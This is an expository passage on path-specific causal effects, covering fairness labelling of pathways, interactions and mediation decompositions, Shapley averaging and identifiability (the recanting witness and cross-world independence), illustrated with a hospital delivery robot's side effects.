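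The total effect of being a woman rather than a man is −18 percentage points, through two pathways. The direct effect is the change in the admission rate if women's admission rates applied to men's choice of departments. The rate would be 0.75 × 62 + 0.25 × 22 = 52%, 2 points above the men's 50%. The effect through department choice is the change if men's admission rates applied to women's choice of departments. The rate would be 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30%, 20 points below the men's.

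The university could treat department choice as a resolving variable, arguing that applicants chose freely and that each department can only pick from the people who apply. Only the direct pathway would then count, and by that measure the university did not discriminate against women and, if anything, favoured them.

A critic could reject that label. Perhaps schools steered girls away from the courses that the less selective department requires, or the university funds fewer places in the subjects that women prefer. If so, both pathways count, and women are 18 points worse off. The two sides can agree about the graph, the applicants and every number in the table and still reach opposite conclusions. More admissions data would not settle the disagreement, but evidence about how students choose departments might change someone's mind about the label.

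Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether a predictor breaks the rule. They construct two causal models that generate identical data. In one, the best predictor follows the rule because it uses a resolving variable. In the other, it breaks the rule because it adds the protected attribute to a second feature, even though the sum equals that resolving variable.

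#### Labelling pathways

Other researchers label the pathways themselves. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) build on Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 rule that the effect along every forbidden pathway must be zero or within a stated tolerance. Among the probability distributions that satisfy this rule, they look for the one closest to the observed data, which they call a "fair world", and base decisions on it.

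Nabi and colleagues use the example of a hotline for reports of child abuse, where staff decide whether to send a caseworker. A direct effect of race on that decision is clearly forbidden. An effect through family circumstances that predict abuse may be acceptable. Race might also affect whether the authorities later separate the child from the family, and they suggest forbidding both the direct pathway to that outcome and the one through the hotline's decision. They write that users must label the pathways for each case, generally with advice from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public, and they do not defend any particular set of labels.

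A rule Chiappa proposed in 2019 also requires the effect along discriminatory pathways to be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that such rules place no requirement on permitted pathways, and they add the requirement that a permitted pathway should have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome. Suppose a lender accepts income as a legitimate pathway, and one group repays 5 percentage points less often because of lower incomes. The lender's predicted repayment rates for the two groups may then differ by 5 points through income, but should not differ by 10.

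On the ward, this requirement would catch the double dose. The hospital could require the pathways through the delivery to have an effect of 9, the same as an ordinary delivery. With the double dose, the effect is 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot fails the test even though every pathway involved is permitted.

Plečko and Bareinboim write the labels as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each pathway that business necessity permits. With all zeros, predictions must not differ between groups (statistical parity). With all ones, the prediction must capture everything that the attribute reveals about the outcome (predictive parity). A well-known theorem shows that no predictor can satisfy both except in degenerate cases. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the two criteria as the ends of a range, with the other labellings in between. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) also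 defines a predictor's fairness with causal versions of these two criteria.

Classifying every pathway as either allowed or forbidden may be too coarse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a middle category, weak business necessity, which allows a pathway as long as one component of its effect is zero. A ward manager who would accept a door being open for a minute might welcome a similar category.

#### Who sets the labels

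Plečko and Bareinboim say that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine which pathways are permitted, but the legal requirements can be vague. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), business necessity has no exact definition, though it is generally understood to mean that the business could not function without the disparity. Courts therefore have to decide case by case. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) mentions *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a dispute about promotion exams. The US Supreme Court's majority in effect permitted the pathway through the exam when it held that the defendants could not argue that the results were inconsistent with business necessity.

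*Be Intentional About Fairness!* describes a legal test of necessity in which a company may show that its practice is a business necessity and still lose, if the plaintiff can point to a less discriminatory practice that serves the business equally well. The hospital could apply the same test to the fire door. With one corridor, the robot needs to prop the door open, and the side effects total −2 for someone who accepts necessary means. If the hospital opens a second corridor without a fire door, the robot no longer needs to prop anything open, and the same trip through the fire door now has side effects of −5. A necessity label therefore needs checking whenever the alternatives change.

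### What a ban on pathways costs

Nilforoshan and colleagues tested how banning all effects along a forbidden pathway changes the outcomes that people care about. They simulated 100,000 college applicants in two racial groups. One group has fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers its members' preparation for college and their test scores. The college sees only race and test score and can admit a fixed share of applicants.

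Race affects the admissions decision along several pathways in this model. The researchers forbade the pathway from race through educational opportunity to the test score and then to the decision, because it might reflect access to test coaching. They permitted the pathway through actual preparation and the direct use of race, as in affirmative action. They computed the best admissions policy that met this restriction, valuing both the number of graduates and the number of students admitted from the disadvantaged group.

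The best policy that satisfied the ban was a lottery in which the college admitted every applicant with the same probability, regardless of race or test score. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and more diversity, so everyone who valued graduation and had a neutral or positive view of diversity would have preferred them. The researchers prove that, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies the ban has an alternative that all such people would prefer.

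The ban leads to a lottery because it requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been, had race been different along the forbidden pathway. For the applicant with the highest chance of all, this is possible only if every one of those counterparts has the same chance. In the simulation, the counterparts include people at every test score in the other group, so everyone in that group has the same chance. Applying the same argument to someone in that group shows that everyone in the first group has it too.

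The argument assumes that race affects test scores in varied and unpredictable ways. If changing applicants' race shifted every score by the same number of points, the college could set different thresholds for the two groups and still obey the ban. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform shifts would be rare. Adding a variable that race does not affect, such as age, leads to the strange result that the college must admit students by age alone. Some other versions of path-specific fairness compare larger groups of applicants instead of applicants with identical records. The lottery theorem does not apply to these versions, but the policies that satisfy them are still typically worse for everyone. In slides for a talk on the paper, Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to optimise directly for the outcomes people want.

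*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) raises a related objection, that causal definitions of fairness can favour policies that seem intuitively unfair even when the protected attribute has no causal effect on the decision. Removing forbidden pathways is therefore not enough to make a decision good.

These results are about a ban's consequences, so a person who believes that a college should never hold unequal schooling against an applicant could accept the theorems and still keep the ban. But that person should know what the ban gives up. The hospital, for example, has no smoke curtain, so if it bans every effect along D → W, the robot must stay idle and the ward misses out on a gain of 4.

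Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, later defined path-specific excess loss as the amount by which a predictor's error grows when the designer removes the effect along one pathway. They prove that these losses add up to the total excess loss from removing the effects along all the pathways.

Their simplest example has an attribute that affects the outcome directly, with strength α, and also through a mediator. Removing the direct pathway narrows the gap between the two groups' average predictions by α and raises the mean squared error by α²/2. Removing a weak direct effect therefore adds little error, since halving α halves the reduction in the gap but cuts the added error to a quarter. Removing the indirect pathway often adds more error. In this example the predictor has to ignore the mediator completely, so it also loses the mediator's information about differences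 between members of the same group.

Plečko and Bareinboim divide the reduction in the gap by the loss to get the causal fairness/utility ratio, which lets a designer compare pathways. They conclude from several real datasets that fairness and utility are almost always in tension. Some earlier studies found negligible trade-offs, but Plečko and Bareinboim reply that these often used criteria such as equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies, so a good predictor loses little utility by meeting them. Their conclusion broadly supports Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that such losses exist, and their ratio adds a way to compare them.

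The loss from blocking a pathway can also help to decide whether the pathway belongs to the task. Plečko and Bareinboim report that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have used a sufficient loss of accuracy to justify business necessity. The hospital could do the same. The ward loses 6 if the fire door is shut, which is a reason to treat the open door as a necessary means. It gains 2 if the wheels are silenced, so nobody can defend the noise as necessary. But the calculation doesn't determine how large a loss is large enough.

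### Whether labelling solves the problem

Nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage, and pathway labels partly solve this problem. The hospital only needs to describe how the delivery is supposed to help the patient, which takes one or two pathways, and treat the rest of the measured effect as a side effect. It doesn't have to list the lift, the door frame and the power sockets. The side effect still covers only harms included in the measure of ward welfare.

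Labels also narrow disagreements. A doctor and a fire officer who might otherwise argue about whether the robot is safe can agree on all four figures and find that they differ only over how to label one arrow, D → W, which contributes −3. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes a similar division of work, in which a data scientist measures how much of a disparity each causal mechanism explains, and so how much comes from mechanisms that business necessity does not cover.

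Someone still has to judge what is acceptable, because the method cannot. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding which parts of the environment to protect "a complicated ethical decision". Fairness researchers have laws, court cases and years of public argument to draw on, and they still ask the user to label the pathways. People labelling pathways for a hospital robot would have much less to draw on, and a general-purpose agent that takes on a new task every few minutes would need new labels each time.

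It is also unsettled whether the label marks the pathway itself as objectionable or only the effect along it. Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, asks the same question about whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects. On mornings when the ward staff have already propped the fire door open, the robot's effect along that pathway is 0. A fire officer who cares about the risk would not object to the robot on those mornings. An officer who thinks robots should never interfere with fire doors would object to any plan that includes propping one open, whatever its effect. The figures in the hospital's table are relevant only to the first officer's concern.

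## When pathways interact, the parts do not add up

The hospital could add up the figures for its side pathways because the robot's pathways did not interact. Some harms occur only when two conditions hold at once, and then adding the separate figures gives the wrong total.

### A harm that needs two pathways

Suppose the fire door keeps the robot's noise out of the ward as long as it is shut. Suppose also that the hospital has installed sprinklers, so an open door no longer adds any risk by itself. The other equations stay the same, but the welfare equation becomes

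W = 10G − R − 6ND.

The product ND is 1 only if there is noise and the door is open. If the robot acts, ward welfare is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, so the total effect is 3.

Pearl's procedure measures each pathway alone, holding the others at their values for an idle robot. The open door is therefore measured with D = 1 and N = 0, and the noise with N = 1 and D = 0. In both cases ND is 0, so welfare does not change. The medicine and the drowsiness contribute 10 and −1, so the four effects sum to 9, which omits the harm of 6 that the open door and the noise cause together.

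The hospital could instead start from the full plan and remove one pathway at a time, which gives what Weinberger calls necessary effects. Without the noise, welfare would be 9 instead of 3, so the noise accounts for −6. Without the open door's effect on the ward, welfare would also be 9, so the door accounts for −6 too, and the hospital counts the same harm twice.

| Pathway | Measured alone | Measured by removal |
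|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +10 | +10 |
| Drowsiness | −1 | −1 |
| Open door | 0 | −6 |
| Noise | 0 | −6 |
| Sum | 9 | −3 |
| Actual total effect | 3 | 3 |

Benefits can disappear in the same way. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works.

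The two measurements can also err in the opposite directions. Suppose the open door lets in a draught, and either the draught or the noise is enough to wake the patients, with an effect of −6 whether one or both are present. The total effect is still 3. Measured alone, the door and the noise now give −6 each, and the sum is −3. Measured by removal, each gives 0, because the other would have woken the patients anyway, and the sum is 9. Weinberger uses this kind of case to show that adding effects measured alone can count the same outcome twice.

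### Pearl's formula for the total

A formula that holds with or without interaction combines the natural direct effect, NDE = E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a*)], with the indirect effect of the reverse change, from the action a back to the reference a*. In the reverse change, the action stays at a, and only the mediator returns to its reference value:

NIE<sub>rev</sub> = E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a)].

Both expressions contain E[Y(a, M(a*))], which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

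NDE − NIE<sub>rev</sub> = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a*)] = total effect.

This is Theorem 3 in Pearl's paper, which also states that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change.

With the door as the mediator, the robot's direct effect is the noise, and its indirect effect is everything that passes through the door. The direct effect is 0 because a noisy robot behind a shut door disturbs nobody. The reverse indirect effect is −3, because shutting the door again while the robot keeps running lowers welfare from 3 to 0. The formula gives a total effect of 0 − (−3) = 3. The total is the same if we start with the indirect effect, which is 9. The reverse direct effect is 6, because silencing the robot with the door open raises welfare from 3 to 9, and the formula gives 9 − 6 = 3.

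In a linear model, such as the robot's original one, the formula reduces to a plain sum. In the new model, opening the door is worth 9 on a quiet ward but 3 when noise comes in through it.

### Interaction within a label and across labels

Interaction is not a problem if the hospital gives the interacting pathways the same label, because it can then measure them together. If the open door and the noise are both side pathways, switching both on makes ND equal to 1, and their joint effect is −6. The task pathways contribute 9, and the two parts sum to 3.

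A problem arises when the hospital permits the open door as a necessary means but not the noise. The task pathways alone give 9 and the noise alone gives 0, so neither accounts for the −6.

| Label for the open door | Label for the noise | Task pathways alone | Side pathways alone | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 9 | −6 | 0 |
| Task | Side | 9 | 0 | −6 |
| Side | Task | 9 | 0 | −6 |
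| Task | Task | 3 | 0 | 0 |

So a hospital need not worry about every interaction in its model, only about those between a task pathway and a side pathway.

Redrawing the graph sometimes puts an interaction under one label. The hospital could add a variable L for noise heard on the ward, with L = ND and W = 10G − R − 6L, and label every pathway through L as a side pathway. The door's route to the delivery stays permitted, and the parts are 9 and −6. But this counts the door's share of the disturbance as a side effect. A ward manager who had accepted the open door and its consequences would have to change her mind just to make the parts add up.

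### Putting the pathways in order

Another fix is to switch the pathways on one at a time and record the change at each step. The changes always sum to the total because each step begins where the last one ended. In the order medicine, drowsiness, door, noise, the robot's changes are +10, −1, 0 and −6. If the noise comes before the door, the noise gets 0 and the door gets −6, so whichever of the two comes second gets the full −6.

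With k pathways there are k! possible orders, so the robot's four pathways have 24. These orders give only two different answers, because the result depends only on whether the door comes before or after the noise. A model with more interactions can give many more.

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, counted the ways to split a total effect among pathways when there are two mediators and one affects the other. This graph also has four pathways, and the effect along each has eight versions, depending on which of the other three are switched on. Choosing one version for each pathway gives 8<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 possible sums, of which 24 equal the total effect. For n mediators in a causal sequence there are (2<sup>n</sup>)! valid decompositions, which is 40,320 for three mediators.

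The 24 decompositions already assume we know which mediator comes first in time, so this knowledge does not reduce their number. With a single mediator there are two decompositions, and Daniel and colleagues point out that choosing between them means assigning the interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary in many contexts.

Researchers still choose an order when they need one. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, removes the influence along four pathways in a fixed sequence. He also says that such a measure should be zero for any pathway with no influence, and that it may be desirable for the direct and indirect parts to add up to the total.

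The first property does not work in reverse, since a side pathway can score 0 and still have an influence. By Díaz's definition, a pathway has an influence if changing what travels along it would change the outcome under at least one setting of the other pathways. The robot's noise has an influence in this sense because it affects the outcome when the door is open. Yet it scores 0 when measured alone and in any order that places it before the door.

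### Reporting the interaction separately

The hospital could also report the −6 separately from both parts, as a third figure. VanderWeele (2013) showed in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* that what researchers often take for the indirect effect splits into a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interaction. For the robot, with the door as the mediator, the direct effect is 0, the pure indirect effect is 9 and the mediated interaction is −6.

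A year later, VanderWeele's *A unification of mediation and interaction* (2014) divided the total effect into four parts by also splitting the direct effect in two. These two parts are the effect of the action when the mediator is absent and the reference interaction, which arises when the mediator would have been present without the action. The other two are the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect.

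The extra part matters if the door is sometimes open for other reasons. Suppose the staff prop it open one day in three, and an open door is enough for the medicine to arrive. When the robot is idle, average welfare is then 9 ÷ 3 = 3. When it runs, welfare is 3 every day, so the total effect is 0.

*Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas for a mediator that is either present or absent. Y(1, 0) is welfare when the robot acts and the door is shut, and the other combinations are written the same way. The interaction is I = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0), which for the robot is 3 − 0 − 9 + 0 = −6. M(1) and M(0) are the average values of the door variable with and without the robot.

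| Part | Formula | Door otherwise shut | Staff open it one day in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect with the door shut | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | 0 | −2 |
| Mediated interaction | I × [M(1) − M(0)] | −6 | −4 |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] | +9 | +6 |
| Total effect | | 3 | 0 |

On days when the staff open the door, the robot contributes only noise to the disturbance. That −2 is part of the noise's own effect, and the hospital can count it as a side effect without any argument. Only the remaining −4 is in dispute, because on those days the robot both made the noise and opened the door. The four-way split therefore narrows the problem to cases where the action produced both conditions.

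Separating out the mediated interaction doesn't solve the problem, since someone still has to decide whether that interaction belongs to the task. The number of terms can also become unmanageable, because any group of two or more pathways might interact. Four pathways give 11 possible interaction terms, and ten give 1,013. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) extends this kind of split to two mediators, including the case where one affects the other.

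In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that statisticians often treat the interaction figure as a nuisance, although it can carry important clinical information. On the ward, it shows that the hospital can prevent the whole disturbance by acting on either cause. Rubber wheels would recover all 6 points, and so would a second, soundproof curtain behind the door, so buying both would recover no more than buying one.

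### Averaging over the orders

If no order is better than another, the hospital can average over all of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed this averaging in 1953 as a way to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players, and the resulting shares always sum to the total. The noise comes after the door in half of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is half of −6, or −3. The door also gets −3, so the four shares sum to 10 − 1 − 3 − 3 = 3.

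Several groups have applied this average to pathways. Plečko and Bareinboim define a Shapley value for the loss of accuracy from removing a discriminatory pathway, averaged over every order in which a designer could remove the pathways. In *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) needed a similar average for the LEADER trial, which randomly assigned 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes to liraglutide or a placebo. A patient could die after a cardiovascular event, after damage to small blood vessels, after both in either order, or after neither, which makes five paths.

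Deng and colleagues assign each step on these paths a risk from either the liraglutide group or the placebo group. The effect along a path is the change in deaths when every step on it switches from the placebo risk to the liraglutide risk. This change depends on the risks at the other steps, so it is generally different when those steps all have placebo risks than when they all have liraglutide risks. Even in a simple model with one illness and two paths to death, the path effects do not sum to the total effect. Taking the Shapley average makes them add up. The study's clearest finding, which did not require averaging, was that switching only the risk of a first cardiovascular event lowered deaths, while switching the risks of death itself had no detectable effect.

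Averaging also requires a researcher to decide what to put in order and which orders to allow. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns Shapley values to single arrows instead of whole pathways. For a graph with three arrows, it averages over three of the six possible orderings.

The shares also depend on how the modeller divides up the pathways. Suppose the robot's noise consists of a rattle and a hum, and only the two together are loud enough to disturb anyone through the open door. The harm of 6 now depends on three pathways, and each gets −2. Nothing on the ward has changed, but the noise's share has grown from −3 to −4 and the door's has shrunk from −3 to −2.

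The average is also hard to interpret. Daniel and colleagues report that, with one mediator, the averaged effects match what a particular randomised experiment would show, but that they know of no similar interpretation for two or more mediators. Here the noise makes the ward worse off by 6 or not at all, depending on the door, although the average is 3. Daniel and colleagues suggest reporting how much each effect varies across the orders as well as its average. The noise effect has a standard deviation of 3 around its average of −3, and the medicine effect has none, so the reader can see that the −3 conceals an interaction.

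### Charging the interaction to the side part

A designer could defend an order based on the pathways' labels. The hospital asked for the task, so it can switch on the task pathways first and count any further change as a side effect. If the open door is permitted and the noise is not, the task is worth 9 and the side effects are 3 − 9 = −6. This is Pearl's theorem with task pathways in place of indirect ones and side pathways in place of direct ones, and it avoids choosing among the other orders. The hospital used the same method when it measured ward welfare after the lift trip and subtracted the permitted effect.

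The opposite convention, counting the interaction as part of the task effect, would give the noisy robot a side-effect score of 0. A silent robot would get the same score, so the hospital would have no reason on this measure to prefer the silent one. Counting the interaction as a side effect is the better rule for judging an agent that could have avoided the side pathway.

On the question of blame, the manufacturer could fairly object that the manager's permission to leave the door open caused half the problem, since the noise would otherwise be harmless. That objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to fit quieter wheels.

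The draughty ward is a more serious problem for the rule, because either the draught or the noise is enough to wake every patient. The permitted pathways alone give 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which equals the total, so the noise has a side effect of 0. This correctly reflects that quieter wheels would not help, but it leaves out the harm the noise would have done without the draught. If the hospital then hangs a curtain that stops the draught but not the sound, the side effect drops from 0 to −6, though the robot makes the same noise as before.

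A cautious hospital could measure the noise both ways and keep the worse figure, which is −6 on both wards. But on the draughty ward the parts would then sum to 3 − 6 = −3 when the total is 3, and the other repairs were meant to keep the parts adding up to the total.

### What a pathway effect measures

Weinberger argues that all these repairs attempt something impossible, because the contributions of interacting pathways cannot be fully separated. He considers it generally "misleading" to describe path-specific effects as a decomposition of the total. In his view, a path-specific effect describes how the outcome would respond if a particular change in the action passed along one pathway while the others behaved as though the action had not changed. Each such effect is well defined even when the effects along different pathways do not sum to anything useful.

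On this reading, the two columns of figures for the robot do not conflict, because people in different situations need different figures. In Weinberger's example, a woman who does not take the birth-control pill and wonders what it would do to her through one pathway needs that pathway's effect measured alone. A woman who already takes it and wonders what would be different without that pathway needs the effect measured by removal. Similarly, a hospital with no robot can learn from the 0 that opening its fire door on a quiet day does no harm. A hospital that already runs the robot can learn from the −6 that silencing it would gain 6.

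In his later paper on discrimination, Weinberger points out that changing a person's race from black to white and from white to black are different changes with different effects, so talk of a pathway's "contribution" is ambiguous. The same ambiguity can arise in the invented university from earlier, where the figures summed because women's admission rate was 2 points higher than men's in both departments. Suppose the lead were 2 points in the less selective department and 6 in the more selective one. The direct effect of being a woman is then 3 points given the departments that men choose, but 5 points given the departments that women choose. Women's overall rate is 35%, which is 15 points below men's. The effect through department choice is still −20 points, so adding 5 gives the correct total of −15, while adding 3 gives −17. Even so, neither 3 nor 5 is the true size of the direct pathway's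 contribution, because the contribution has no single true size.

Weinberger's argument seems right, and it limits how far we can isolate side effects. An agent's action has no fixed amount of side effect for a good enough model to reveal. But once the hospital has chosen its labels, it can still calculate that the plan would achieve 9 if only the task pathways carried the action's influence, and that blocking the side pathways in the plan as it stands would gain 6. Neither figure depends on an order or an average, and a designer needs just one of them to reward only the permitted effect or to decide which fault to fix.

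The hospital can also check whether this problem affects its labels by measuring the side pathways both alone and by removal. If the two figures agree, the task and side parts sum to the total and the hospital can use either figure. For the robot's noise, with the open door permitted, the effect is 0 measured alone and −6 measured by removal. Under the earlier rule of refusing any plan with side effects worse than −4, the hospital would send the robot if it used the effect measured alone or the Shapley value of −3, but would keep it idle if it measured by removal.

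## Which pathway effects can be learned from data

All the figures for the robot so far come from known equations. A real hospital has records instead, and it can run trials, such as sending the robot on randomly chosen days or having staff hold the fire door open or shut while it works. An effect is identifiable if data like these, together with the causal graph, determine its value. A trial always gives the total effect, but there are pathway effects that no trial can identify. These include the harm done by a means that the task requires, which is the effect the hospital would most like to know.

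### One patient under two actions

Estimating the natural direct effect requires Y(a, M(a*)), the outcome under the action a with the mediator as it would be under the reference action a*. This is a nested counterfactual, meaning one counterfactual inside another. To observe it, a doctor would have to give a patient the drug and, at the same time, withhold it to see how much aspirin the patient takes without it. She could withhold the drug one month and give it the next, but this works only if the patient's condition is the same in both months.

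In one large trial, doctors assign both the drug and the aspirin at random, which gives the average of Y(a, m) for each aspirin dose m. In another, they withhold the drug and record who takes aspirin, which gives the distribution of M(a*). Neither trial shows how a patient's Y(a, m) is related to the same patient's M(a*).

Suppose nobody recovers without the drug, the drug never works without aspirin, and the two together cure half of all patients. Suppose half of all patients take aspirin when they are off the drug. If these are the patients the combination cures, the natural direct effect is a cure rate of 50%. If they are the other half, the effect is zero. Each trial would give the same results in either case.

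### The cross-world assumption

Researchers usually fill this gap with an assumption called cross-world independence. It holds that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a*) for every value m. In the example, knowing whether a patient would take aspirin off the drug would then give no information about whether the drug and aspirin together would cure that patient. The average outcome becomes

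E[Y(a, M(a*))] = Σ<sub>m</sub> E[Y(a, m)] × P(M(a*) = m),

and each factor on the right comes from one of the two trials. The example gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 25%. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that Pearl saw this assumption as the key to identifying natural effects from experiments, because it allows a researcher to piece the two distributions together.

The objection is that no experiment can test the assumption, because it relates what happens to a patient on the drug to what the same patient would do off it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it "fundamentally metaphysical" for this reason. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) says it remains the most controversial of the standard assumptions for mediation.

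Cross-world independence is easy to assume without noticing. In a structural causal model, M(a*) depends on the mediator's background noise and Y(a, m) on the outcome's, so assuming that the two noise terms are independent implies that M(a*) and Y(a, m) are independent too.

The cross-world independence assumption can easily be false. Patients prone to headaches take more aspirin when they aren't on the drug, and they may respond differently to the drug too. Doctors who record this tendency can do the calculation separately for each group, but they can't be sure they have recorded everything relevant. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a practical case in which the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

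### The recanting witness

For some pathways, even independent noise is not enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked which path-specific effects a researcher could compute from the results of every possible experiment. Their answer depends only on the graph and on which pathways the researcher has selected. A path-specific effect is not identifiable if the graph contains a variable R, other than the action itself, such that

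- a selected pathway leads from the action to R,
- a selected pathway continues from R to the outcome, and
- another pathway from R to the outcome is not selected.

Avin and colleagues call R a recanting witness because on the selected pathway it takes the value it would have if the agent had acted, and on the other pathway the value it would have if the agent had not. If the graph has no such variable, and each noise term affects only one variable, experimental data are enough to determine the effect.

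One example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness and the effect is not identifiable. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

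In the hospital, the robot opens the fire door D, which leads to the delivery but also puts the ward at risk. D is a recanting witness whenever the pathway through it to the delivery is labelled as part of the task and the pathway through it to the risk to the ward is labelled as a side effect. What can be learned from a trial therefore depends on which of the three ways we label the robot's pathways.

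| What the hospital accepts as part of the task | Recanting witnesses | Do experiments fix the side effects? |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine's benefit only | Door and delivery | No |
| Everything that follows from the delivery | Door | No |
| Everything that follows from the delivery or from the means it requires | None | Yes |

With the most permissive labels, the noise is the only side effect, and its path separates from the task's path at the robot's action. More generally, Avin and colleagues prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. Identification generally fails when a harm branches off later, either from a means to the task, as with the door, or from the task's success, as with the drowsiness.

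Pathway effects are harder to learn when an agent plans over more steps. Farquhar and colleagues find that, in their model of an agent that acts repeatedly, experiments can identify only effects over a single time step. The state of the environment after the first step is a recanting witness because it influences both the later task and the part of the environment that the designer wants to protect.

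### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A small example shows why the recanting witness defeats every experiment. Let U be a fair coin, and suppose that the wind decides by this coin whether a door D stands open (1) or shut (0). Two devices each read the door's position, and the outcome is 1 if their readings disagree. There are two candidate models of the robot's influence on the door:

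- In model 1, the robot has no influence, so D = U.
- In model 2, D = U when the robot is idle (A = 0), but when it acts (A = 1) it opens a shut door and shuts an open one, so D is the opposite of U.

| Coin U | Model 1, idle | Model 1, robot acts | Model 2, idle | Model 2, robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shut | shut | shut | open |
| 1 | open | open | open | shut |

In both models the door is open on half of all days, with or without the robot. Both devices read the same door, so they always agree and the outcome is 0. If an experimenter sets the door by hand, the models still match, because the coin and the robot no longer matter. If she fixes one device's reading, the other still reads a door that is open half the time. Every experiment or combination of experiments has the same results in both models.

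The robot's effect through the first device alone depends on what happens when the first device reads the door as it would be if the robot acted, and the second reads it as it would be if the robot were idle. In model 1 these two door positions are the same, so the devices agree and the effect is 0. In model 2 they are always opposite, so the devices disagree and the effect is 1. More data cannot show which model is right, because both would fit the data equally well however many days were recorded.

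Avin and colleagues' proof works the same way, with a noise term that has three values. Their two models also give the same results in every experiment, but under the path-specific change the outcome has probability 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

This result covers only what the graph guarantees. Knowing more about the equations can make an effect learnable even when the graph alone does not. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception. The robot's original equations are linear, so the hospital needs only the door's average position with and without the robot, which a trial provides. The problem arises when a task pathway and a side pathway from the door interact, as the two devices do.

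### Simulators and bounds

Unlike a trial, a simulator can run the same day twice with the same random numbers, first with the robot idle and then with it active. The programmer stores the door's position from the idle run, so both positions are available, and the simulator can pass one to the first device and the other to the second. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they note that the extra independence assumptions are acceptable in simulated environments.

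But the answer depends on whether the simulator's equations are correct. An engineer who built the simulator on model 1 could check it against every experiment on a ward that follows model 2 and find no error, yet the pathway effect would still be wrong. This is less of a problem for software, where an engineer can often copy the real system, run both copies from the same state and control the random numbers.

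When there is no such simulator, experiments may still narrow the effect to a range. Suppose the robot has silent wheels, and an open fire door endangers only a patient too drowsy to escape smoke, so that W = 10G − R − 6RD. As before, the medicine arrives whenever the door is open. Without the robot, the staff prop the door open on 20% of days. The robot uses its own wedge, which slips in one run out of ten, so the door is open on 90% of days when the robot is used.

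Welfare is 3 on a day with the door open and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6 without the robot and 2.7 with it, a total effect of 2.1. If the delivery and the drowsiness belong to the task, the side effect is the total effect minus what the task pathways would achieve alone. The size of each part depends on whether the wedge slips on days when the staff would have propped the door open, and no trial can establish this.

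| When the wedge slips | Door open both with and without the robot | Task effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on days when the staff would have opened the door | 10% of days | 6.9 | −4.8 |
| Regardless of what the staff would have done | 18% of days | 6.42 | −4.32 |
| Never on those days | 20% of days | 6.3 | −4.2 |

The middle row assumes cross-world independence. The other two rows are the lowest and highest values that the trial results allow. A hospital that refuses any plan with side effects worse than −4 can refuse this one without knowing which row is true, but with a limit of −4.5 it could not decide. In the two-device example, the range runs from 0 to 1, which is too wide to help.

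*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives such ranges for the natural direct effect with two mediators in sequence, when only the cross-world assumption fails. The hospital could also shrink the range by asking the staff each morning whether they plan to open the door, which would record the half of the comparison that otherwise goes unobserved.

### Changing the question

Other methods redefine the effect so that data can determine it. An interventional effect gives each case a mediator value drawn at random from the values that occur under the reference action, instead of the value that case would have had. In the drug example, each patient on the drug would receive an aspirin dose picked at random from the doses that patients take when they are off the drug. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that the formula for the natural effect still applies under a modified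 definition like this one, so the answer is again 25%. This requires no cross-world assumption, but the 25% is no longer an average of what would happen to each patient on the drug with the aspirin dose that patient would have taken off it.

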